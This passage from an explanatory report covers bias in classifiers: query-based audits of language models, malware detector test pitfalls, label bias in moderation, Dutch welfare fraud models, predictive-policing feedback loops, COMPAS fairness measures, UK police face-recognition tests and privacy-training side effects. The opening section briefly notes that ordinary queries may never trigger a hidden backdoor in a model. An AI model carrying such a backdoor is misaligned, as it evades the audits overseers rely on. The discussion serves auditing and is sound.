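A company that uses a model through a query interface can't read its activations, but it can run the experiments that Karvonen and colleagues used to judge the tools. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but it could return values above "max". After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. An AI agent can complete an investigation, with 5 to 15 such edits, for about $1 to $2.

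This method shows what in the prompt causes a known behaviour. It doesn't reveal the internal mechanism or the training data responsible. Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable, and Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have special insight into their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same examples predicted the effects of edits equally well.

Queries are much less useful for finding behaviours that nobody has noticed. If a fault occurs in one response in 1,000, a sample of 30 responses has a 97% chance of missing it. Ordinary queries may also never trigger a backdoor.

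## How bias enters a security classifier

Many of a classifier's faults start in its training data, where people can look for them without examining the model's internals. The term "bias" covers two different problems. Sampling bias is a mismatch between a model's training or test data and the cases it handles in use, and it often makes a detector look better than it is. Group disparity is a difference in error rates between groups, as when a fraud model wrongly flags women more often than men.

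Sampling bias can cause group disparity. Google Play is the main Android app store in Western countries, while other stores are more common further east. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) trained DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, on apps from Google Play. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78 on other Google Play apps but only 0.27 on apps from other stores. The best of the five detectors tested reached 0.30 on those apps. A developer who tests only on Google Play apps would not notice how poorly the detector protects people who use other stores.

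### Which files are in the data

Malware researchers often split their files at random into training and test sets, so some training files are newer than some test files. Malware comes in families of similar variants, so a detector trained on a variant from 2016 easily recognises one from 2015. In real use, it would have had to classify the 2015 variant without having seen any others from that family.

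Many test sets also contain far too much malware, which raises precision. A detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% has an F1 score of 0.71 if 10% of the test files are malicious, and 0.89 if 90% are.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured both effects on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They took 10% as a realistic share of malware, since estimates ranged from 6% to 19%. The table shows F1 scores for DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector that uses data on which functions in an app call which others. The malware share applies to both training and testing.

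| Training and test files | Malware share | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split of all three years | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The scores in the third row look excellent, but a program that called every file malicious would score 0.95 on such a test.

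Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files. The benign and malicious files must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can tell them apart by their age, for instance by Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use. Under these rules, a deep-learning detector did best, with an average score of 0.64 over two years, and MaMaDroid, which had the highest published score, came last.

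These problems are common in security research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Forty-nine of the papers' authors answered a survey, and all agreed that their own work might suffer from at least one pitfall.

Arp and colleagues also tested DREBIN on benign apps from Google Play mixed with malware from Chinese stores. DREBIN caught 96% of that malware, but only 85% when the malware also came from Google Play. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the mixed data, one of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

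Detectors did even worse in newer evaluations. DREBIN scored 0.90 when Chow and colleagues took benign apps and malware from different groups of stores, but only 0.08 when they swapped the stores in the test data. The best of five detectors averaged 0.46 on Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 that were sampled to be representative. On one older dataset, DREBIN's average ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on which year it trained on.

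Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android datasets and found that 40 did not follow at least three of their five recommendations. One recommendation concerns labels from antivirus engines. Researchers often leave out apps that only a few engines flag. Requiring at least four engines to flag an app removes more than half of all flagged apps from a large public collection, and the malware that remains may be easier to detect.

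Larger datasets help with only some of these problems. *LAMDA* (2025) covers more than a million apps over 12 years and confirms that standard models get worse with time, but Chow and colleagues object that its size doesn't remove the biases they found. *McNdroid* (2026), with 858,859 apps, provides ready-made splits for training on older files and testing on newer ones. Retraining is also only a partial solution, because an extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that retrained detectors may still perform unevenly over time.

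Research on language models has similar weaknesses. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found at least one pitfall in every paper it reviewed on language models and security. Those papers discussed fewer than 16% of these pitfalls.

### Who assigns the labels

A model can learn the prejudices of the people who label its training data, even when the sample is representative. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 10% of harmless posts in one dialect as abusive, and 5% in another. An abuse filter that reproduces their judgements perfectly will have the same false positive rates, but a test that relies on the reviewers' labels will show no errors.

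According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive, so part of the problem lay in the labelling. A later study by Sap and others found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Switching to another dataset is unlikely to be enough, because another team found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

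These results are for older classifiers, but newer language models also treat the dialect differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested the reward models used in post-training. The models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models were more likely to continue a text in standard English even when it was written in the dialect, and this effect was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody". A moderation system built on such a model could have the same bias. Neither paper measured how often language models wrongly remove posts, so the results don't show whether moderation has become more or less fair since 2019.

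### What the labels and features stand for

A label may also record something other than what the operator wants to find. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked people each year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). But the label "fraud" in the training data covered accidental breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. Someone who misunderstood a form because their Dutch was poor could therefore count as a fraud case.

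The model had 315 inputs, about 20 of which concerned language. These can act as proxies for ethnic origin because they carry much of the same information. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and scored two copies of the same records, one with every language field set to poor Dutch and the other to good Dutch. People were 2.22 times as likely to be in the high-risk group with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. When only the recorded gender differed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in that group.

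These experiments show which groups the model flagged more often, but not whether it was wrong more often about them, because Lighthouse Reports had no data on the outcomes for each group. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Rotterdam suspended it in 2021 and said the city had found bias it could not eliminate.

### What the loss rewards

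Rotterdam's training data contained about 12,700 people, only 52 of them under 27. A representative dataset of that size would have contained about 880. Training reduces the total loss over all records, so such a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a change to the weights lowers the loss by 0.01 for each of the roughly 12,650 older people but raises it by 2 for each of the 52 younger people. The first effect lowers the total loss by about 126 and the second raises it by only 104, so training will still make the change.

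If the model were wrong about all 52 young people, its overall accuracy on these data would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, so the damage would be easy to miss. About 7% of the city's actual welfare recipients were under 27, so the same fault would affect far more people there. Age was also the most important input in the model, and being young raised a person's score.

### When decisions become data

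A classifier can also influence its own future training data. Suppose two districts have 100 offenders each. Police make 40 checks in the first and 20 in the second, and each check finds one offender. The records now show 40 offenders in the first district and 20 in the second, so a model learns that the first is twice as risky. If police then move ten checks from the second district to the first, the next records show 50 and 10. The first district now looks five times as risky, although each district still has 100 offenders.

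Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) demonstrated this feedback loop by applying a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents, as Lum explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016). Estimates based on health surveys, however, suggested that people used drugs in many parts of the city.

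Critics raised several objections, which Lum answers in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*:

- PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys provide a comparison that doesn't depend on police records.
- The surveys indicate where drug users live, and people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings.
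- PredPol trains on crime reports rather than arrests. The Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and neighbourhoods can differ in how often residents report crime.

PredPol has also pointed out that its algorithm uses no data on race (The Markup, 2021), but a neighbourhood can be a proxy for race, just as language can be a proxy for origin. A more serious limitation is that Lum and Isaac ran a simulation and did not examine predictions that police had used. Their results show that the loop can occur, but not how strong it has been in any real city.

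Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Each day, a program draws a ball to decide where to send an officer and then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of that colour. The chance that the next added ball belongs to district B is

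n_B × λ_B / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

where n is the number of balls for a district and λ the chance of finding a crime there on a visit. If the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with 40 and 20 balls, the first district's long-run share of patrols is random, but averages two thirds. The program never learns that the districts are alike.

With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the result is more extreme, and all patrols eventually go to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, B at first receives 52.4% of the added balls, which is also its fair share of patrols. But this increases B's share of the urn, which makes B more likely to receive the next ball.

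Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the data regardless of where the police are. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula by Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6% of patrols, very close to its fair share. This assumes that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't. In their simulations of PredPol itself, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports.

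Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that police discover, and a larger share of them in places that police visit often. In the example with 40 and 20 checks, the first district gets two thirds of the checks, so the program keeps a third of its records and two thirds of the second district's. About 13 remain from each, and the model learns that the risks are equal. The correction adjusts only for the number of visits, so it fails if police are more likely to record the same behaviour in one district than in the other.

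### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

When Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, it tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The city chose an interpretable type of model with 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the share of people wrongly flagged to be the same in every group, which is one of several definitions of fairness.

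The first version failed this test. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and that those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which few operators do, and found that they showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

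The city then reweighted the training data so that some records counted more than others. Suppose past investigators considered 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants worth investigating. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes both groups count as about 50. The other 60 Western applicants get a weight of 0.83, and the other 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so using other inputs as proxies for nationality doesn't improve the model's predictions.

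In a test on earlier applications, reweighting removed nearly all the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the difference between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

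The excess of investigations probably came from sampling bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias, though chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but a difference of that size can easily arise at random.

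It is also unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with people. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application.

Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. It went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

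## How bias is measured, with police face search as the test case

Amsterdam defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of people in every group. The choice of definition matters because a classifier that meets one common definition usually fails the others.

### Three definitions from one table

Suppose a classifier checks 100 people from each of two groups for fraud. Fifty people in group A have committed fraud, but only 20 in group B have.

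| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Real cases missed | 10 | 4 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Others left alone | 40 | 76 |
| Flag rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

A classifier has equal flag rates if it flags the same share of each group. It has equal error rates if its true positive rate and false positive rate are each the same across groups, and equal precision if its flags are equally likely to be right in each group. The classifier in the table has equal precision, but it flags innocent people in group A at four times the rate of innocent people in group B.

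This follows from the base rates. Every correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, here a quarter. The correct flags make up a share p × true positive rate of the group, where p is the group's base rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who are not real cases gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%.

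An operator could require a false positive rate of 5% for both groups. If the classifier still found 40 real cases in group A, it would wrongly flag 2.5 people there on average, and its precision for group A would rise to 94%. A flag would then be more reliable for A than for B. If the operator instead required equal flag rates, with 35 people flagged in each group, the classifier would miss at least 15 real cases in A and wrongly flag at least 15 people in B, however good it was.

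A classifier can have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups only if the groups have equal base rates, or if it makes no false alarms or finds nothing. When base rates differ, even a perfect classifier would flag the groups at different rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some US judges see the score when they decide on bail or a sentence. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its journalists counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked whether police arrested each person for a new crime within two years.

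| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of real cases missed | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not rearrested, it had labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had labelled white defendants as lower risk more often than Black defendants.

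Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, because about six in ten people labelled higher risk were arrested again, whether they were Black or white. The company considered this measure, called precision, the relevant one because a judge who sees a score doesn't know who will reoffend.

Each side was right about its own measure. Later in 2016, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula above and applied it to this dispute, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in general. The formula also shows how much of the gap comes from the base rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black ones, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, which is 17 points below the rate for Black defendants. The actual gap was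 21 points.

The gap still matters, because equal precision doesn't help a defendant who is wrongly labelled high risk. But equal false positive rates would have required a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, so two people with the same estimated risk could get different labels. Northpointe's defence also depends on the arrest data. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the "correct" predictions reflect policing rather than crime, and equal precision is weaker evidence of fairness.

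### Early tests of face analysis

The best-known early evidence of unequal errors in face recognition is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photos of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

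*Gender Shades* tested whether programs could tell women from men, not whether they could recognise a person. NIST, the US standards institute, tested recognition in 2019 with 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photos. When the algorithms compared two photos of different people, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data matter.

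Large gaps persist in newer systems. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites research on the top-performing system as of March 2025. False matches were 358 times as common among women over 65 from West Africa as among men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. These groups match the categories in NIST's published results. They are two extremes, so most differences between groups are smaller. But a ratio like this can matter even if false matches are rare. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of photos in a million for the men and 358 in a million for the women. A search through 10,000 photos of people from the same group would return a false match about 1% of the time for the men and 97% of the time for the women.

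### The test of the UK police database

UK police use face recognition mainly to try to identify an unknown person in a photo, such as a still from a security camera. The software compares this photo, called the probe, with custody photos in the Police National Database and returns a list of the most similar people. It can exclude candidates whose similarity score falls below a threshold. Trained operators look at the results, and an investigating officer decides what to do next.

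The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's software, made by Cognitec. The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups, Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match the software returned was therefore wrong.

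With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The difficulty is deciding when it should return nobody. The table shows how often a search for someone not in the database returned at least one wrong person, and how often a search for someone who was in it found them.

| Group | Wrong match, threshold 0.7 | Wrong match, 0.8 | Wrong match, 0.85 | Correct match, 0.8 | Correct match, 0.85 | Correct match, 0.9 |
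|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

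At a threshold of 0.8, the software found nearly everyone who was in the database, but false matches were very unequal between groups. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches but moved the disparity to misses, as the software missed 2% of Asian, 9% of white and 13% of Black volunteers. The most affected group also changed, from Black women, who had the most false matches at 0.8, to Black men, who had the most misses at 0.9. However, the difference between Black men and women at 0.9 fell just short of statistical significance in the laboratory's test.

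A false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion, while a miss leaves police without a lead. Someone who cares most about protecting innocent people would accept the misses at 0.9. On these photos, 0.85 was also a good compromise: the software found 97.4% of the people it should have found and returned a wrong match in 0.2% of the other searches.

The size of the disparity depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.8, false matches were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, but at 0.7 they were only about five times as common. The difference, however, grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio alone would make the lower threshold look fairer, even though that threshold exposed far more people in both groups to false matches.

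Precision depends on how often the person in a real probe is in the database, so the laboratory did not measure it. If 10% of probes showed someone in the database, a search at a threshold of 0.8 that returned someone would include the right person about 53% of the time for Black women and more than 99% of the time for white people, so an officer would be seriously mistaken to treat the two results alike.

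### Who appears among the false matches

A false match in this kind of search harms the person whose custody photo the software returns, not the unknown person in the probe. Police take custody photos on arrest, so the person harmed may never have been convicted of anything. Most, but not all, false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe.

The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear first in the list if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. The arrest shares in the table come from the counts it used.

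| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates, no threshold | Share of top false candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

White men are the largest group among the false candidates because police search for so many of them. The laboratory notes that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. But Black women's share of the false candidates is nine times their share of arrests. The threshold reduces the number of false candidates in every group but increases the relative imbalance between groups.

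### What the test leaves open

The volunteers' photos were much better than many that police use. Faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Correct matches get lower scores when the image is a blurred still from a shop camera, so a threshold of 0.85 could discard many of them. The test also covered only the algorithm, not the officers who check its results.

A sample of 401 people is enough to show that the differences exist but not to measure them precisely. The 9.9% rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The rate for white volunteers is 0.04%, with an equally large standard error, so the ratio between the two rates is too uncertain to take literally.

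The size of the police database is a greater problem. It holds more than 19 million custody photos, about 100 times as many as the test used. The laboratory's rule of thumb is that, as long as false matches are rare, searching ten times as many photos produces about ten times as many false matches. By that rule, the 0.2% false match rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to roughly 20%. At a threshold of 0.9, the test found no false matches in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, which would be about 8% in the full database.

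The balanced database also distorts the comparison between groups. If the police database had the same mix as the arrests, it would contain about 190,000 photos of Black women and 13 million of white men. A search for a Black woman would then have about six times as many similar people to confuse her with as in the test, and a search for a white man more than 400 times as many. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the gap between these groups could be much smaller in real searches, or even reversed, so the published rates can't simply be applied to police use in Britain.

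### Two other systems on the same volunteers

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it made no mistakes on the same photos at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. (Each company has its own scale, so these numbers can't be compared with Cognitec's.)

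Outside this range, differences appeared again. At a threshold low enough to give a false match rate of 5% overall, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At a very high threshold, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers. It found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. In Cognitec's results, Black women had been easier to find than Black men.

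Idemia's algorithm is clearly better than Cognitec's on this test, and it made no errors across a wide range of thresholds. But a test on which a system gets everything right is too easy to show where that system starts to fail. Results with poor photos and a database of millions would be more useful.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined a live system, in which cameras scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist, so a false match affects a passer-by. The test used volunteers who walked past police cameras in London on sunny days. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of the people it should have, and about one in 5,700 other people set off a false alert.

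Because wanted people are rare in a crowd, even a rate that low can produce about as many false alerts as correct ones. If 57,000 people walked past and ten of them were on the watchlist, the system would raise about nine correct alerts and ten false ones.

The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at this threshold and called the system equitable. At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts were significant and the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the limit of one per 1,000 people suggested in national police guidance, so the laboratory called that setting not equitable.

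Its conclusion at 55 is based on very few errors. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Three cases are too few to show whether the groups' false alert rates differ. All three evaluations treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as acceptable, or nearly so, which makes a smaller test easier to pass. The share of people the system recognised also varied with street conditions, from 84% on Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, slightly more than it varied between groups.

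### How police responded to a higher threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. An earlier review by the laboratory had found that the database search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which according to its own documents greatly reduced the bias.

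The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. One document describes the search as "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

This decision is harder to judge because police did not record how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and only about 2% of the correct ones. If real searches gave similar results, the forces mainly lost false matches. With poor photos, they could have lost many correct ones too, so the complaint may have had some merit. Either way, the council chose more leads over fewer false matches, and the people who would be falsely matched as a result had no say in the decision.

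One figure from Scotland suggests that few searches succeed. A review involving the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches or verifications in 4,006 searches, or 2%. These included 24 from a separate database of child abuse images. An officer should therefore expect most candidates to be wrong. The low rate doesn't mean that the software is inaccurate, because many of the people police look for won't be in the database.

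The Home Office published the Cognitec and Idemia results in December 2025. Emily Keaney of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use. Without that number, outsiders can't tell which of the laboratory's results come closest to current practice.

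A Home Office spokesperson said the replacement algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". That is true only within the range of thresholds where the algorithm made no errors. If police forces again asked for more leads and got a lower threshold, some of the differences between groups could return.

### When officers treat a match as proof

The Home Office's main reassurance is that trained officers review every result. Cases in the United States show how this can fail.

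In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photo. The document police received with the match stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. Police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft.

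The same city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking in 2023. Police had again run a face search first, and the victim then picked her from a set of photos in which her picture was eight years old. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail after a false match in 2019, although he had been about 30 miles away at the time of the crime.

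The two pieces of evidence police appeared to have in the Williams and Woodruff cases, a face match and a witness identification, weren't independent. The software searches a large collection of photos for the people who look most like the offender, so a witness who then sees one of them next to random strangers is quite likely to choose that person. The choice mostly confirms the resemblance the software already found. Evidence of a different kind, such as a phone record or an alibi, is much more informative.

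In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after face searches. It found 15 police departments that had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of the people in the known cases are Black. This is consistent with the higher false match rates in tests, but it doesn't show how much those rates contributed, because the mix of people in police searches and photo collections also matters and nobody has published the total number of searches. Other cases probably never became public.

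Williams sued, and under a 2024 settlement Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone based on a face search alone. They also need independent evidence before they put a person found this way in a photo line-up. These rules directly address the error in his case and would help even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

Some critics don't think better rules are enough. Guariglia (2025) writes in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, considers police face recognition too dangerous whether or not it is accurate. Equal error rates would not answer this objection, because it is about the power to identify people at all.

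According to Wilding and Boffey, the council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests in the UK from searches of the national database as of November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. Wilding and Boffey also report that a live system in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. Thompson says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. He took legal action against them.

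### The inspection and the planned law

After the laboratory's results came out, the government asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces use these searches. Its findings appeared in November 2026. CaraComp reports that UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold was raised in 2024, but the two figures may cover different systems, so the rise doesn't prove that forces have lowered the threshold further.

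The inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches "without carrying out sufficient checks", the same mistake as in the American cases. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of the reason. These gaps also make it impossible to count false matches or compare them between groups. Some forces had kept custody photos that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches. The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

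The data protection regulator had raised related concerns. In August it called on police to follow its recommendations on handling the data, according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026).

Police use of face recognition in the UK is governed by a "patchwork" of laws and regulations, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. POST cites 2025 Home Office research in which 64% of the public supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it. A government consultation ended in February 2026, and on 4 November the government announced new legislation and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

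The planned Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses of facial recognition in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but says lawmakers still have to define the safeguards.

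## How fixing one risk can worsen another

When UK police chiefs raised the match threshold for face searches, forces soon noticed that they were getting fewer leads. The side effects of other remedies are easier to miss. For example, training a classifier with privacy protections can make it less accurate for a small group, and a developer who then tests only for data leaks will not notice.

### Private training and small groups

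Differentially private training clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested what this does to a rare class by training a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8. With ordinary training, the network recognised 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s. With private training at ε = 6.2, accuracy fell to 77% for 8s and 98% for 2s.

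Each batch of 256 images contained two or three images of the digit 8 and about 28 of the digit 2. In ordinary training, the 8s are harder for the network to classify, so their gradients are longer, which partly makes up for their small number. Clipping removes this advantage. With a clipping limit of 1, the 8s in a batch could add at most 2 or 3 to the summed gradient in any direction and the 2s up to 28, while the noise in that direction had a standard deviation of 0.8. Clipping alone or noise alone did much less damage, with 93% accuracy on 8s in each case.

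Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. Developers often give a rare class's examples extra weight, but they can't simply do this here, because the privacy calculation assumes a fixed limit on each record's influence.

In 2023 another team suggested that the gap mostly arises when developers reuse settings, such as the step size, that they chose for ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six. Choosing new settings for private training narrowed the gap on two of these four, but removed the added gap completely on only one. New settings didn't help with the digit 8, which the researchers had also made rare. The result also depends on the measure. On an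 income dataset, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC.

### Equal error rates and memorisation

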